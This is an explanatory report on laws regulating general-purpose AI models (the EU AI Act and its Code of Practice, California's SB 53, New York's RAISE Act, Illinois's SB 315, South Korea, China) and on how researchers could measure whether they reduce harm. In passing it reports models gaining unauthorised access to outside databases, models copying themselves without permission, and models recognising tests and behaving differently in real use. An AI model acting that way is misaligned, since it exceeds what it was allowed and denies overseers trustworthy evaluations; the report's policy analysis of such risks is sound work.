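# Evidence on the effectiveness of general-purpose AI model regulation

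## What rules apply to general-purpose AI models?

General-purpose AI models are large models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that can do many kinds of work and that other companies build into their products. Several governments now place legal duties on the companies that train them. The European Union's duties began in August 2025, and those of California and South Korea in January 2026. New York and Illinois follow in 2027. China has regulated chatbots and similar services since 2023. The Western duties mostly require companies to test their models for dangerous abilities, document how they handle the risk, and report to a regulator or the public.

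Judging whether such rules work involves three questions that people often confuse: whether developers comply, whether the law changed their conduct, and whether harm fell. A company can comply fully with a law that requires only what it already does, and it can change its conduct a great deal without making anyone safer.

### Basic terms

The usual definition of a general-purpose AI model comes from EU law and is reproduced in *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. A model qualifies if it "displays significant generality", does a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and fits into many downstream products. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before release.

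The developer (EU texts say "provider") is the company that trains a model and makes it available under its own name. The EU rules also apply to companies based elsewhere, such as in California, if they offer their models in Europe. Many businesses fine-tune someone else's model, meaning they train it a little further on their own data. Under guidelines explained in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a business becomes the developer of a new model only if its extra training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Even then, it has to document only its own changes.

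Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the output improves. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The laws use this total, not FLOPS, which usually means operations per second.

Three amounts of training compute recur in the statutes and guidelines: 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). An amount above which a legal duty applies is called a compute threshold. The European Commission associates 10^23 FLOP with a model of about one billion parameters trained on a large dataset, which is small by current standards. It puts the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run in the tens of millions of euros.

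### The European Union

The AI Act sorts general-purpose models into two classes. The basic duties, whose text appears in the European Commission's *Article 53*, fall on every developer that places such a model on the EU market. It must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, its training and its test results, and hand it over on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
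- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rightsholders who have opted out of data mining;
- publish a summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Only the last of these has to reach the public. Developers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

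Whether the rules apply depends mainly on a model's generality, which is hard to measure. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP of compute and can generate language, or images or video from text. The rules may still cover a versatile model below that threshold or exclude a narrow one above it, and the guidelines don't bind the courts. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, don't have to meet the documentation duties or appoint a representative, but they must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of the training data.

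The second class is models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most advanced models of their time, whose failures or misuse could cause large-scale damage. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can change the threshold as the technology changes.

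A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is not among the most advanced. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end with that decision. If not, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a developer can't postpone them by prolonging a weak case.

*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets out those extra duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and attack. Releasing the model as open source does not exempt the developer from these duties. The duty to mitigate goes further than disclosure, so a developer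 that accurately described a serious risk but did nothing about it would be in breach.

The AI Office can enforce these duties when talking to a developer fails. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office can demand information, demand access to a model to test it, require mitigation, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

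### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves many details open. For example, it requires evaluation with state-of-the-art tools but doesn't specify which tools or how much testing is enough. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to supply such details, and the European Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show the Commission that they comply with the Act by other adequate means. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. For the first year, the AI Office also committed to treating signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

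The Code has three chapters. The Transparency chapter is mostly a standard form for documenting a model, and the Copyright chapter sets out what an adequate copyright policy contains. Both are open to any developer. The Safety and Security chapter, by far the longest, is for the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

Under that third chapter, a developer writes a safety framework that sets out how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. It then applies the framework to each model and explains in a report why the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over the model; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Outside evaluators must take part, with some exceptions. The developer itself decides how much risk it will accept, but it must do so in advance and may release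 the model only if the risk stays below that level. The framework and the reports go to the AI Office, while the public gets summaries only where they help to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Some 26 companies were the first to sign the European Commission's AI code, Euronews reported on August 1, 2025 (*Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*). By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed in full, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta, which refused from the start (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*), was still absent, as were the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

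xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed the Safety and Security chapter alone. In a statement that appears in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it accepted that part of the Code promotes safety, called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and described the copyright provisions as overreach. It therefore has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. A signature, in other words, is evidence of the route a developer has chosen. Meta may comply without one, and a signatory may fall short.

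### California, New York and Illinois

Two earlier American attempts to regulate these models are not in force. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models above the same compute threshold that also cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting, among other things, that it singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts, whose recommendations shaped a milder bill.

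That bill became SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It mainly covers frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Any developer of such a model must publish basic information about it at release and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If they change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law also bars retaliation against employees who report dangers.

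The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law. The amendments removed the prohibition and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended Act uses California's compute and revenue thresholds but is still stricter than California's law in some respects. A developer's framework must describe its measures "in detail", incident reports are due within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee compliance.

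The third state law is Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. By most accounts, Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, though the law firm Latham & Watkins gives July 7. Its definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires large developers to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance with the Act every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The penalties match New York's.

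All three laws require large developers to publish a framework and comply with it (DLA Piper, 2026). The duty to comply lets a state attorney general enforce what would otherwise be a voluntary safety policy. State lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). The laws' practical reach is probably wider, because a developer normally releases one model nationwide.

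### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Its safety duties apply to the most advanced systems, and the main criterion is 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks over the life of the system, set up a process for handling safety incidents, and report to the science ministry. The government said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines, which are capped at 30 million won (roughly $20,000).

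China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 15, 2023, apply to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China, whatever the size of the model. Companies must use lawful training data and keep prohibited content out of the output. If a service could influence public opinion, they must also pass a security assessment and file details of the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. Rules on labelling AI-generated content followed in September 2025. Political content is a central concern of the Chinese rules, so even full compliance with them would provide little evidence about the catastrophic risks that the American state laws address.

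### When the duties began, and when they became enforceable

| Law | Main trigger | Duties began | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Interim Measures | Generative AI service open to the public | August 15, 2023 | August 15, 2023 |
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Generality (guide figure: 10^23 FLOP) | August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2026 |
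| EU AI Act, models on the market before August 2, 2025 | As for newer models | Deadline of August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, with further conditions | January 22, 2026 | Fines after a grace period of at least a year |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
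| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties January 1, 2028 | Same dates |

In the EU, developers of new models had binding duties from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them for breaches until August 2026. The AI Office spent that year collecting information and holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which it intends to keep using as its first tool. Any steps developers took to comply during that year were taken without an immediate risk of fines, although developers knew that the Commission would later be able to impose them.

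The AI Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, is another source of confusion because it delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems but not the duties on general-purpose models. The rules for high-risk systems, which are applications in sensitive fields such as hiring or medical devices, now start in December 2027 or August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists these later deadlines among the law's main changes. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) covers both the start of enforcement for general-purpose models and the delay for high-risk systems.

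At the start of December 2026, the Commission has had its full powers for four months, and California's law has been in effect for eleven. New York and Illinois have produced no record. The Illinois audits, which should yield the best evidence, are more than a year away.

### Will federal law override the states?

Congress can override state law by statute (pre-emption), but it has not done so for AI. Over the past year the main attempts at pre-emption were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), and none of these is a statute.

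Executive Order 14365, of December 11, 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a theory that federal rules already override some state AI laws by implication. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the agency has no such authority. By late November neither the task force nor the agency's theory had produced a court ruling, though federal pressure may lead states to change their laws without one. Colorado rewrote its AI law, a broader statute than California's, in May while suits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending.

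Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June congressional draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed on July 23. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that it would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and the assessment of catastrophic risk, with requirements that rise with the size of the developer. The bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which are roughly what SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 cover.

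Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and on November 19 Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum and let more protective state laws stand. For now, the state laws remain in force or on schedule to take effect. A federal statute that displaced them during 2027 would end the Illinois audits before the first one took place.

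### How the laws are supposed to reduce harm

The reasoning behind nearly all these rules is that disclosure leads to better risk management, which leads to less harm.

The first link could hold for several reasons. A company that has to write down how it tests for, say, help with biological weapons may notice that it has no good test. Once the policy is public, researchers, customers and rival companies can compare it with others and complain if it lacks detail. Where the law also requires the developer to follow its policy, quietly dropping a safeguard becomes a legal risk. Regulators can learn from incident reports about failures that a company might prefer to keep to itself, and whistleblower protections make it riskier for a company to publish a false account. The Illinois audit adds an outside check on whether the developer follows the law and its own framework.

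The EU relies less than the American states do on disclosure to bring about improvement through public pressure. Its law directly requires developers to mitigate risks, and the AI Office can take a model off the market. Developers also disclose much of the information to the AI Office in confidence, so improvement in the EU depends more on what officials do with the documents than on public pressure.

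Each link can fail on its own. A framework can be vague, and a developer that sets its own limits can choose ones its model already meets. Better testing prevents harm only if the tests cover the dangers that materialise and the company acts on the results. Careful risk management at covered companies does not reduce the risk from a dangerous model built by a developer outside the law's scope.

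## What would show that a rule on AI models works?

Compliance, changes in conduct and reductions in harm each need separate evidence, which is harder to collect for conduct than for compliance and hardest for harm. For instance, a published safety framework shows that a company has complied with part of SB 53, but not that it now tests its models any differently.

| Level | Question | Evidence that would help to answer it |
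|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Did the developer do what the law requires? | Published frameworks, reports to regulators, audit findings |
| Conduct | Did testing or safeguards change because of the law? | New tests, delayed releases or stronger safeguards, plus a reason to credit the law |
| Outcomes | Did harm fall because of the law? | The number and severity of incidents, set against an estimate of what would otherwise have happened |

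In the EU the first two levels overlap, because developers must have real safeguards in place to comply fully with the duty to mitigate systemic risk. But a safeguard doesn't show that the law had an effect if the developer would have built it anyway.

Measuring the regulator's activity doesn't answer any of these questions. Bennear and Coglianese (2004), in *Evaluating Environmental Policies*, distinguish a programme's outputs from its outcomes. If an enforcement drive leads to more enforcement actions, it has increased an output, but evaluators still have to find out whether pollution fell. The number of information requests that the AI Office sends is also an output.

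The most prominent assessment of the evidence so far is the International AI Safety Report, a research review that governments set up after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) discussed the EU's rules, South Korea's law and SB 53, and judged it "too early to assess in detail" how the new requirements would affect risk management or actual harm. SB 53 and the South Korean law had then been in force for only weeks, and the European Commission could not yet fine anyone under the EU's rules.

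As of December 2026, that judgment still holds for outcomes and partly for conduct. It never covered compliance, which outsiders can now check, at least for the duties that developers carry out in public. Researchers can also compare what developers said and did before and after the laws took effect, though it is much harder to show that a law caused the difference. Ten more months have changed almost nothing about what researchers can show on harm, and even another decade may not be enough for the worst kinds.

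Evidence on compliance normally comes before evidence on outcomes. The OECD's *Regulatory Performance* (2004), a draft report on how governments evaluate tools such as impact assessments and public consultations, recommended simple compliance tests first and outcome tests once a tool is fully working. It also found that countries with little experience sometimes attempted the advanced tests before they understood basic compliance.

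### The counterfactual

To tell whether a law changed something, researchers compare what happened with what would have happened without it. They cannot observe the second outcome, called the counterfactual, so they have to estimate it.

A crude estimate can greatly overstate a rule's effect, as Bennear and Coglianese show with the US Clean Air Act. The Act put stricter rules on counties where the air failed federal standards, and sulphur dioxide then fell faster in those counties than elsewhere. But after adjusting for other differences between the counties, such as income, employment and population, the economist Michael Greenstone could attribute only a small part of the fall to the stricter rules, and that part was generally too small to distinguish from chance.

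Greenstone had nearly twenty years of data and could compare counties under both sets of rules. Researchers studying AI laws have about a dozen companies and a year or so of data. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Suppose a researcher scores how thoroughly each of the 12 tests its models before and after a law. Even if every score changes, at least ten must change in the same direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. If the companies copy one another, they provide fewer than 12 independent observations, so an even larger share of the scores would have to change in the same direction.

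There is also no good comparison group, like the patients in a drug trial who don't take the drug. The leading Western developers sell in both California and Europe and normally release one model everywhere, so no similar group of companies falls outside the laws. The developers that do fall outside them tend to be smaller or to serve other markets.

Release dates are a partial exception. John Lidiard and colleagues at the research institute GovAI noted in June 2026 that companies have sometimes released new models late, or not at all, in the EU and the UK. Such delays affect who can use a model, but they are little evidence of how the developer tested it. They also occurred in the UK, where the AI Act does not apply.

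Developers were already doing much of what the laws require. They began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to do so. In 2025, before SB 53 was in force, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

The laws may still have an effect. Bengio and colleagues write that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. If competition would have led companies to test less, a law that only keeps testing at its old level has worked, even though a before-and-after comparison would show no change. Bengio and colleagues also cite research that found companies kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, so a law could have an effect just by making companies keep them.

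Companies may also act before a law binds them. The AI Act entered into force in 2024, a year before its duties for general-purpose models began. If a developer hired staff and wrote new procedures in 2024 to prepare for the Act, it would appear unaffected by the law in a study that measured changes from August 2025. Measuring from 2024 would capture the preparation, but also the effects of everything else that has happened since. Anticipation can also have the opposite effect, because the later deadline for models already on the EU market gave developers a reason to release before August 2025.

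Meanwhile the technology keeps changing. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, reports that in the year after the law passed, models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The study predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and more serious as models improve, so a rise in incidents during 2026 would be weak evidence that the law had failed. Companies might also do more safety testing without the law, because many of their own frameworks call for stronger precautions as models become more capable. An increase in testing would therefore be weak evidence that the law had succeeded.

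### How many incidents would it take?

Suppose a law halves the rate of some kind of incident, and a researcher counts incidents over equal periods before and after the law. How many incidents would the researcher need to count to detect the drop?

If the law has no effect, each incident is equally likely to fall in either period. If the law halves the rate, each incident has a two-thirds chance of falling in the earlier period. Telling these cases apart is like telling a fair coin from one that lands heads two times in three.

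Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of announcing an effect that doesn't exist (the significance level) and want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting one that does (the power). The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84. For a single toss, the standard deviation is 0.5 for the fair coin and √(2/3 × 1/3), or about 0.47, for the biased one. The gap between the two probabilities is 2/3 − 1/2, or 1/6. The number of incidents needed is then approximately:

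N = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.47) ÷ (1/6)]² ≈ 68

Rounding up to a multiple of three gives 69 incidents, of which about 46 should fall before the law and 23 after it. How long they take to accumulate depends on how common such incidents were before the law.

| Frequency before the law | Length of each period | Total observation time |
|---|---|---|
| Once a week | 46 weeks | About 1 year 9 months |
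| Once a month | 46 months | About 7 years 8 months |
| Once a year | 46 years | 92 years |
| Once a decade | 460 years | 920 years |

Even if a law ended such events altogether, it would take a long record to show that the law worked. With five events before the law and none after, the probability of a split this uneven by chance, in either direction, is 1 in 16, which fails the 5 percent test. With six events before and none after, the probability is 1 in 32, which passes. For a once-a-decade event, that means about 60 years of records before the law and another 60 after it.

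A first year without a catastrophe is almost no evidence that a rule works. If catastrophes would happen once a decade on average without SB 53, the chance of seeing none in its first eleven months is 91 percent if the law does nothing and 96 percent if it halves the risk. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches before the 1986 disaster contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings.

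The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that incidents are independent and that only the law changes between the two periods. Ten incidents caused by one weakness in a popular model provide less information than ten separate failures. If AI use doubles while the law halves the number of incidents per user, the total stays the same.

Evidence about outcomes will have to come from smaller and more frequent events, or from indirect measures. Environmental researchers often measure emissions of toxic chemicals because the effects on health are hard to trace. A rough equivalent for AI is how often outside testers get past a model's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that these attacks have been succeeding less often, though still at a relatively high rate. But they warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently in real use, so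 a better test score doesn't guarantee less harm. No one knows how closely small AI incidents track the risk of a catastrophe, either.

### Why a working law can raise the count

The number of recorded incidents depends on how many happen and what share of them is reported. A reporting law is meant to raise that share, and it may do so faster than it reduces incidents, so the recorded number could rise even while actual incidents fall.

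A law can reduce the number of AI incidents while the number recorded rises. Suppose that 100 incidents happen in the year before a law and 10 percent of them are recorded, for a total of 10. If the law then halves the true number to 50 and leads companies to report 60 percent of them, the recorded total rises to 30. Recorded incidents can also fall while actual incidents rise, if companies learn to classify incidents so that they don't have to report them.

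Researchers could partly avoid this problem by waiting until reporting practice settles and then following the trend from year to year. They couldn't then compare incidents before and after the law, but there is little earlier data to compare with anyway. Bengio and colleagues name the lack of incident reporting as one reason why nobody can tell how well current safety practices work. Researchers could also track only incidents that victims or outside researchers would discover without the developer's help. The share of these that the developer also reported would give a rough estimate of how complete the official record is.

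A regulator should expect some incident reports even if everyone does their job. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert study that shaped SB 53, recommended incident reporting partly because even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm. A regulator that receives no reports at all should therefore suspect a problem with the reporting system before crediting the industry with good safety.

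### Which research designs could work?

A randomised experiment would solve the comparison problem. Bennear and Coglianese call it the best approach where it is possible, but note that true experiments hardly exist in environmental policy. A legislature is unlikely to exempt a random half of AI developers from a rule, but regulators could randomise smaller decisions, such as which models to inspect closely, and then see whether inspection changes what developers do next. The results would still be imprecise because there are so few developers.

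**Comparing documents from before and after a law** is the easiest design to carry out now. A researcher lists the items that the law requires, then checks successive versions of each company's framework for them. The comparison is most persuasive when a company adds something that the law asks for and that the company had little other reason to include. Several developers added sections on harmful manipulation in 2025, the year in which the EU's Code of Practice named it as one of four risks to assess. The Code may have prompted these additions, but so may growing concern about manipulation among researchers, and the same updates added other topics, such as models that copy themselves without permission. A new section in a framework also doesn't show that the company ran any new tests.

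In a **difference-in-differences** study, the researcher measures how much a regulated group changed and subtracts the change in an unregulated group over the same period. If regulated developers went from four safety tests per model to nine, while unregulated ones went from three to six, the estimated effect is (9 − 4) − (6 − 3), or two extra tests per model. The groups can start from different levels, but the method assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the law.

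That is hard to believe when only one group builds the most advanced models. Comparing companies that signed the Code with those that refused is no better. Bennear and Coglianese warn that firms with committed managers are more likely to join voluntary programmes and would probably have performed better anyway. Unregulated companies may also copy the regulated ones, which would make the law's effect look smaller than it is.

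A more promising version compares how the same company handles different risks. For example, SB 53 requires a framework for catastrophic risks but not for discrimination. If a developer's testing for catastrophic risks expanded after the law while its testing for discrimination did not, general growth in the safety budget would not explain the difference well, but the developer's growing worry about catastrophic risks still would.

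One method is to **compare models just above and below a threshold**. A model trained with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP should closely resemble one trained with slightly less, apart from the extra EU duties. If there were hundreds of models near the threshold, a sudden jump in safety testing there would be strong evidence that the law caused it. In practice there are few models to compare, and outsiders often have to guess how much compute went into them. Developers can also plan a training run to stay below the threshold, and those that do may differ from the rest. A company with models on both sides may apply one safety policy to all of them. The comparison would then show no jump, even if the law had changed the whole policy.

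In a case study, a researcher can reconstruct one decision in detail, including who proposed a test, who objected, when lawyers became involved, and whether the company had rejected the same idea before. The strongest case would be one in which a developer refused to do something costly, then did it soon after a regulator asked. Internal emails or testimony would help a great deal, which is one reason whistleblower protections and audits matter for research as well as enforcement.

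Case studies are prone to selection bias because researchers tend to study the episodes that become public. Morgenstern (2017) acknowledged this problem in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, a set of nine case studies that compared 34 forecasts of the effects of environmental rules with later estimates. The forecasts had slightly overestimated both costs and benefits. AI researchers could make similar comparisons if legislators and companies recorded now what they expect each law to achieve.

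For the next two years or so, document comparisons and case studies will probably provide most of the useful evidence about conduct, but neither can show how much harm a law prevented.

### The evidence dilemma

Lawmakers had to decide on rules for AI models without evidence of whether the rules would work. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". AI develops quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Early rules may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

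Some people concluded that governments should hold off on new regulation. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that regulation should rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep the existing rules unchanged until they understand what risks AI adds beyond those of other computer systems.

Casper and colleagues reply that weak evidence is a reason to pass some kinds of law. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. Weak evidence may justify postponing the ban, but it makes the label more useful. Their 15 proposals include registering models, reporting risk assessments and incidents, and protecting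 whistleblowers.

They also expect such rules to change how companies behave. Lawyers often advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents can turn up in court. If the law requires the documents and outsiders can read them, a company has a reason to deal with the dangers it records. Researchers can test this prediction because it is about companies' behavior.

California adopted much of this argument. Bommasani and colleagues recommended "evidence-generating policy" and counted simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence, along with harm that has already occurred. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) then described SB 53 as a blueprint for transparency measures of this kind. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, reaches a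 similar view for a different reason. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The argument suits the American laws better than the AI Act, which relies less on disclosure.

Almost any result would count as a success for a law whose purpose is to produce evidence. Many incident reports from companies would reveal a problem, few would provide reassurance, and even a finding that the law didn't reduce harm would be useful evidence for the next law. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering models above a compute threshold "practically negligible", but they don't measure it. One possible downside is that officials who trust a weak report could be worse off than officials who know they have no information.

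The claim becomes testable if its supporters say in advance what failure would look like. Reasonable signs would include:

- The mandatory documents contain little that companies weren't already publishing.
- Outsiders discover serious incidents that developers should have reported and didn't.
- Officials lack the staff or the access to check what companies tell them.
- Companies stop looking for dangers that they would have to disclose.
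- Legislators write later laws without using the information.

Who assesses the law also matters. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both the California report and *Trust but Verify*, and co-wrote the 2025 commentary on SB 53. Another contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and others have joined Anthropic and OpenAI. They know the law well, but an assessment by people who neither helped design the approach nor work for the companies it covers would be more convincing.

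## Why do the laws count training compute, and how is it counted?

Any study of whether these laws work depends on which models they cover. The EU, the three American states and South Korea all determine coverage mainly by training compute, which a developer can estimate before training starts.

### The standard estimate

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in training, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives the usual approximation, which appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025):

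C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

The formula is for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network. For these, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends counting only the active parameters.

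DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is dense, with 405 billion parameters, and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

| Model | Training compute | EU threshold, 10^25 | US state threshold, 10^26 |
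|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below, by a factor of 3 | Below, by a factor of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above, by a factor of almost 4 | Below, by a factor of 2.6 |

Llama 3.1 405B is therefore presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU, but it isn't a frontier model in California. DeepSeek-V3 is below both thresholds only because inactive parameters don't count. Using all 671 billion of its parameters in the formula would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

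Developers can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the training time in seconds, each chip's maximum speed, and the share of that speed the run achieved, known as utilisation. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation, they would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. But Erben and colleagues put normal utilisation anywhere from 20 to 60 percent, so the same run could take between 45 and 134 days. An outsider who knows the chips and the dates but not the utilisation can therefore be wrong about the compute by a factor of three.

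The Commission lets developers estimate training compute by any method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent. That is a tight margin, since the hardware and parameter methods differed by an average factor of 1.4 across 23 pairs of estimates that Erben and colleagues examined. They wanted developers to report both estimates and use the geometric mean, but the Commission asks for only one.

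The margin matters for models close to the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model whose true total was slightly above 10^25. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 are both too far from the threshold for the margin to make a difference.

### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler (2024) gave the fullest early defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Much of their case is about timing. A regulator that wants to know about a powerful model before its release needs a measure that is available by then. Training compute can be estimated early because developers must plan and reserve chips well in advance. A model's capabilities can't be tested until it exists, and its number of users is unknown until people start using it.

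Compute is also easy to calculate and roughly proportional to the cost of training, so a high threshold spares small firms without the law having to define them. It has also correlated with capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and how well a model predicts the next token. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 language models in which those trained with more compute made smaller prediction errors. The relationship is much looser for individual tasks, and they acknowledge that newer training methods have weakened it.

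Compute is also harder to game than many other measures, because a developer that cuts it to escape regulation will usually end up with a weaker model. More efficient training methods allow the same ability with less compute, but Heim and Koessler expected this improvement to be gradual.

They called training compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm. They wanted regulators to use it as an initial filter to choose which models to evaluate. The evaluations would then determine which safeguards those models need. In their view, risk estimates and capability tests are better guides to danger but are too slow and difficult to serve as the filter.

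By that standard, the EU's rules are mostly sound. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP must assess the model's risks and mitigate those it finds, but the amount of compute doesn't determine which safeguards it must adopt. The threshold can still catch a harmless model, in which case the developer does some unnecessary paperwork and testing. It can also miss a dangerous model, which the regulator may then not examine at all, so laws that use a compute threshold need some way to bring in models below it.

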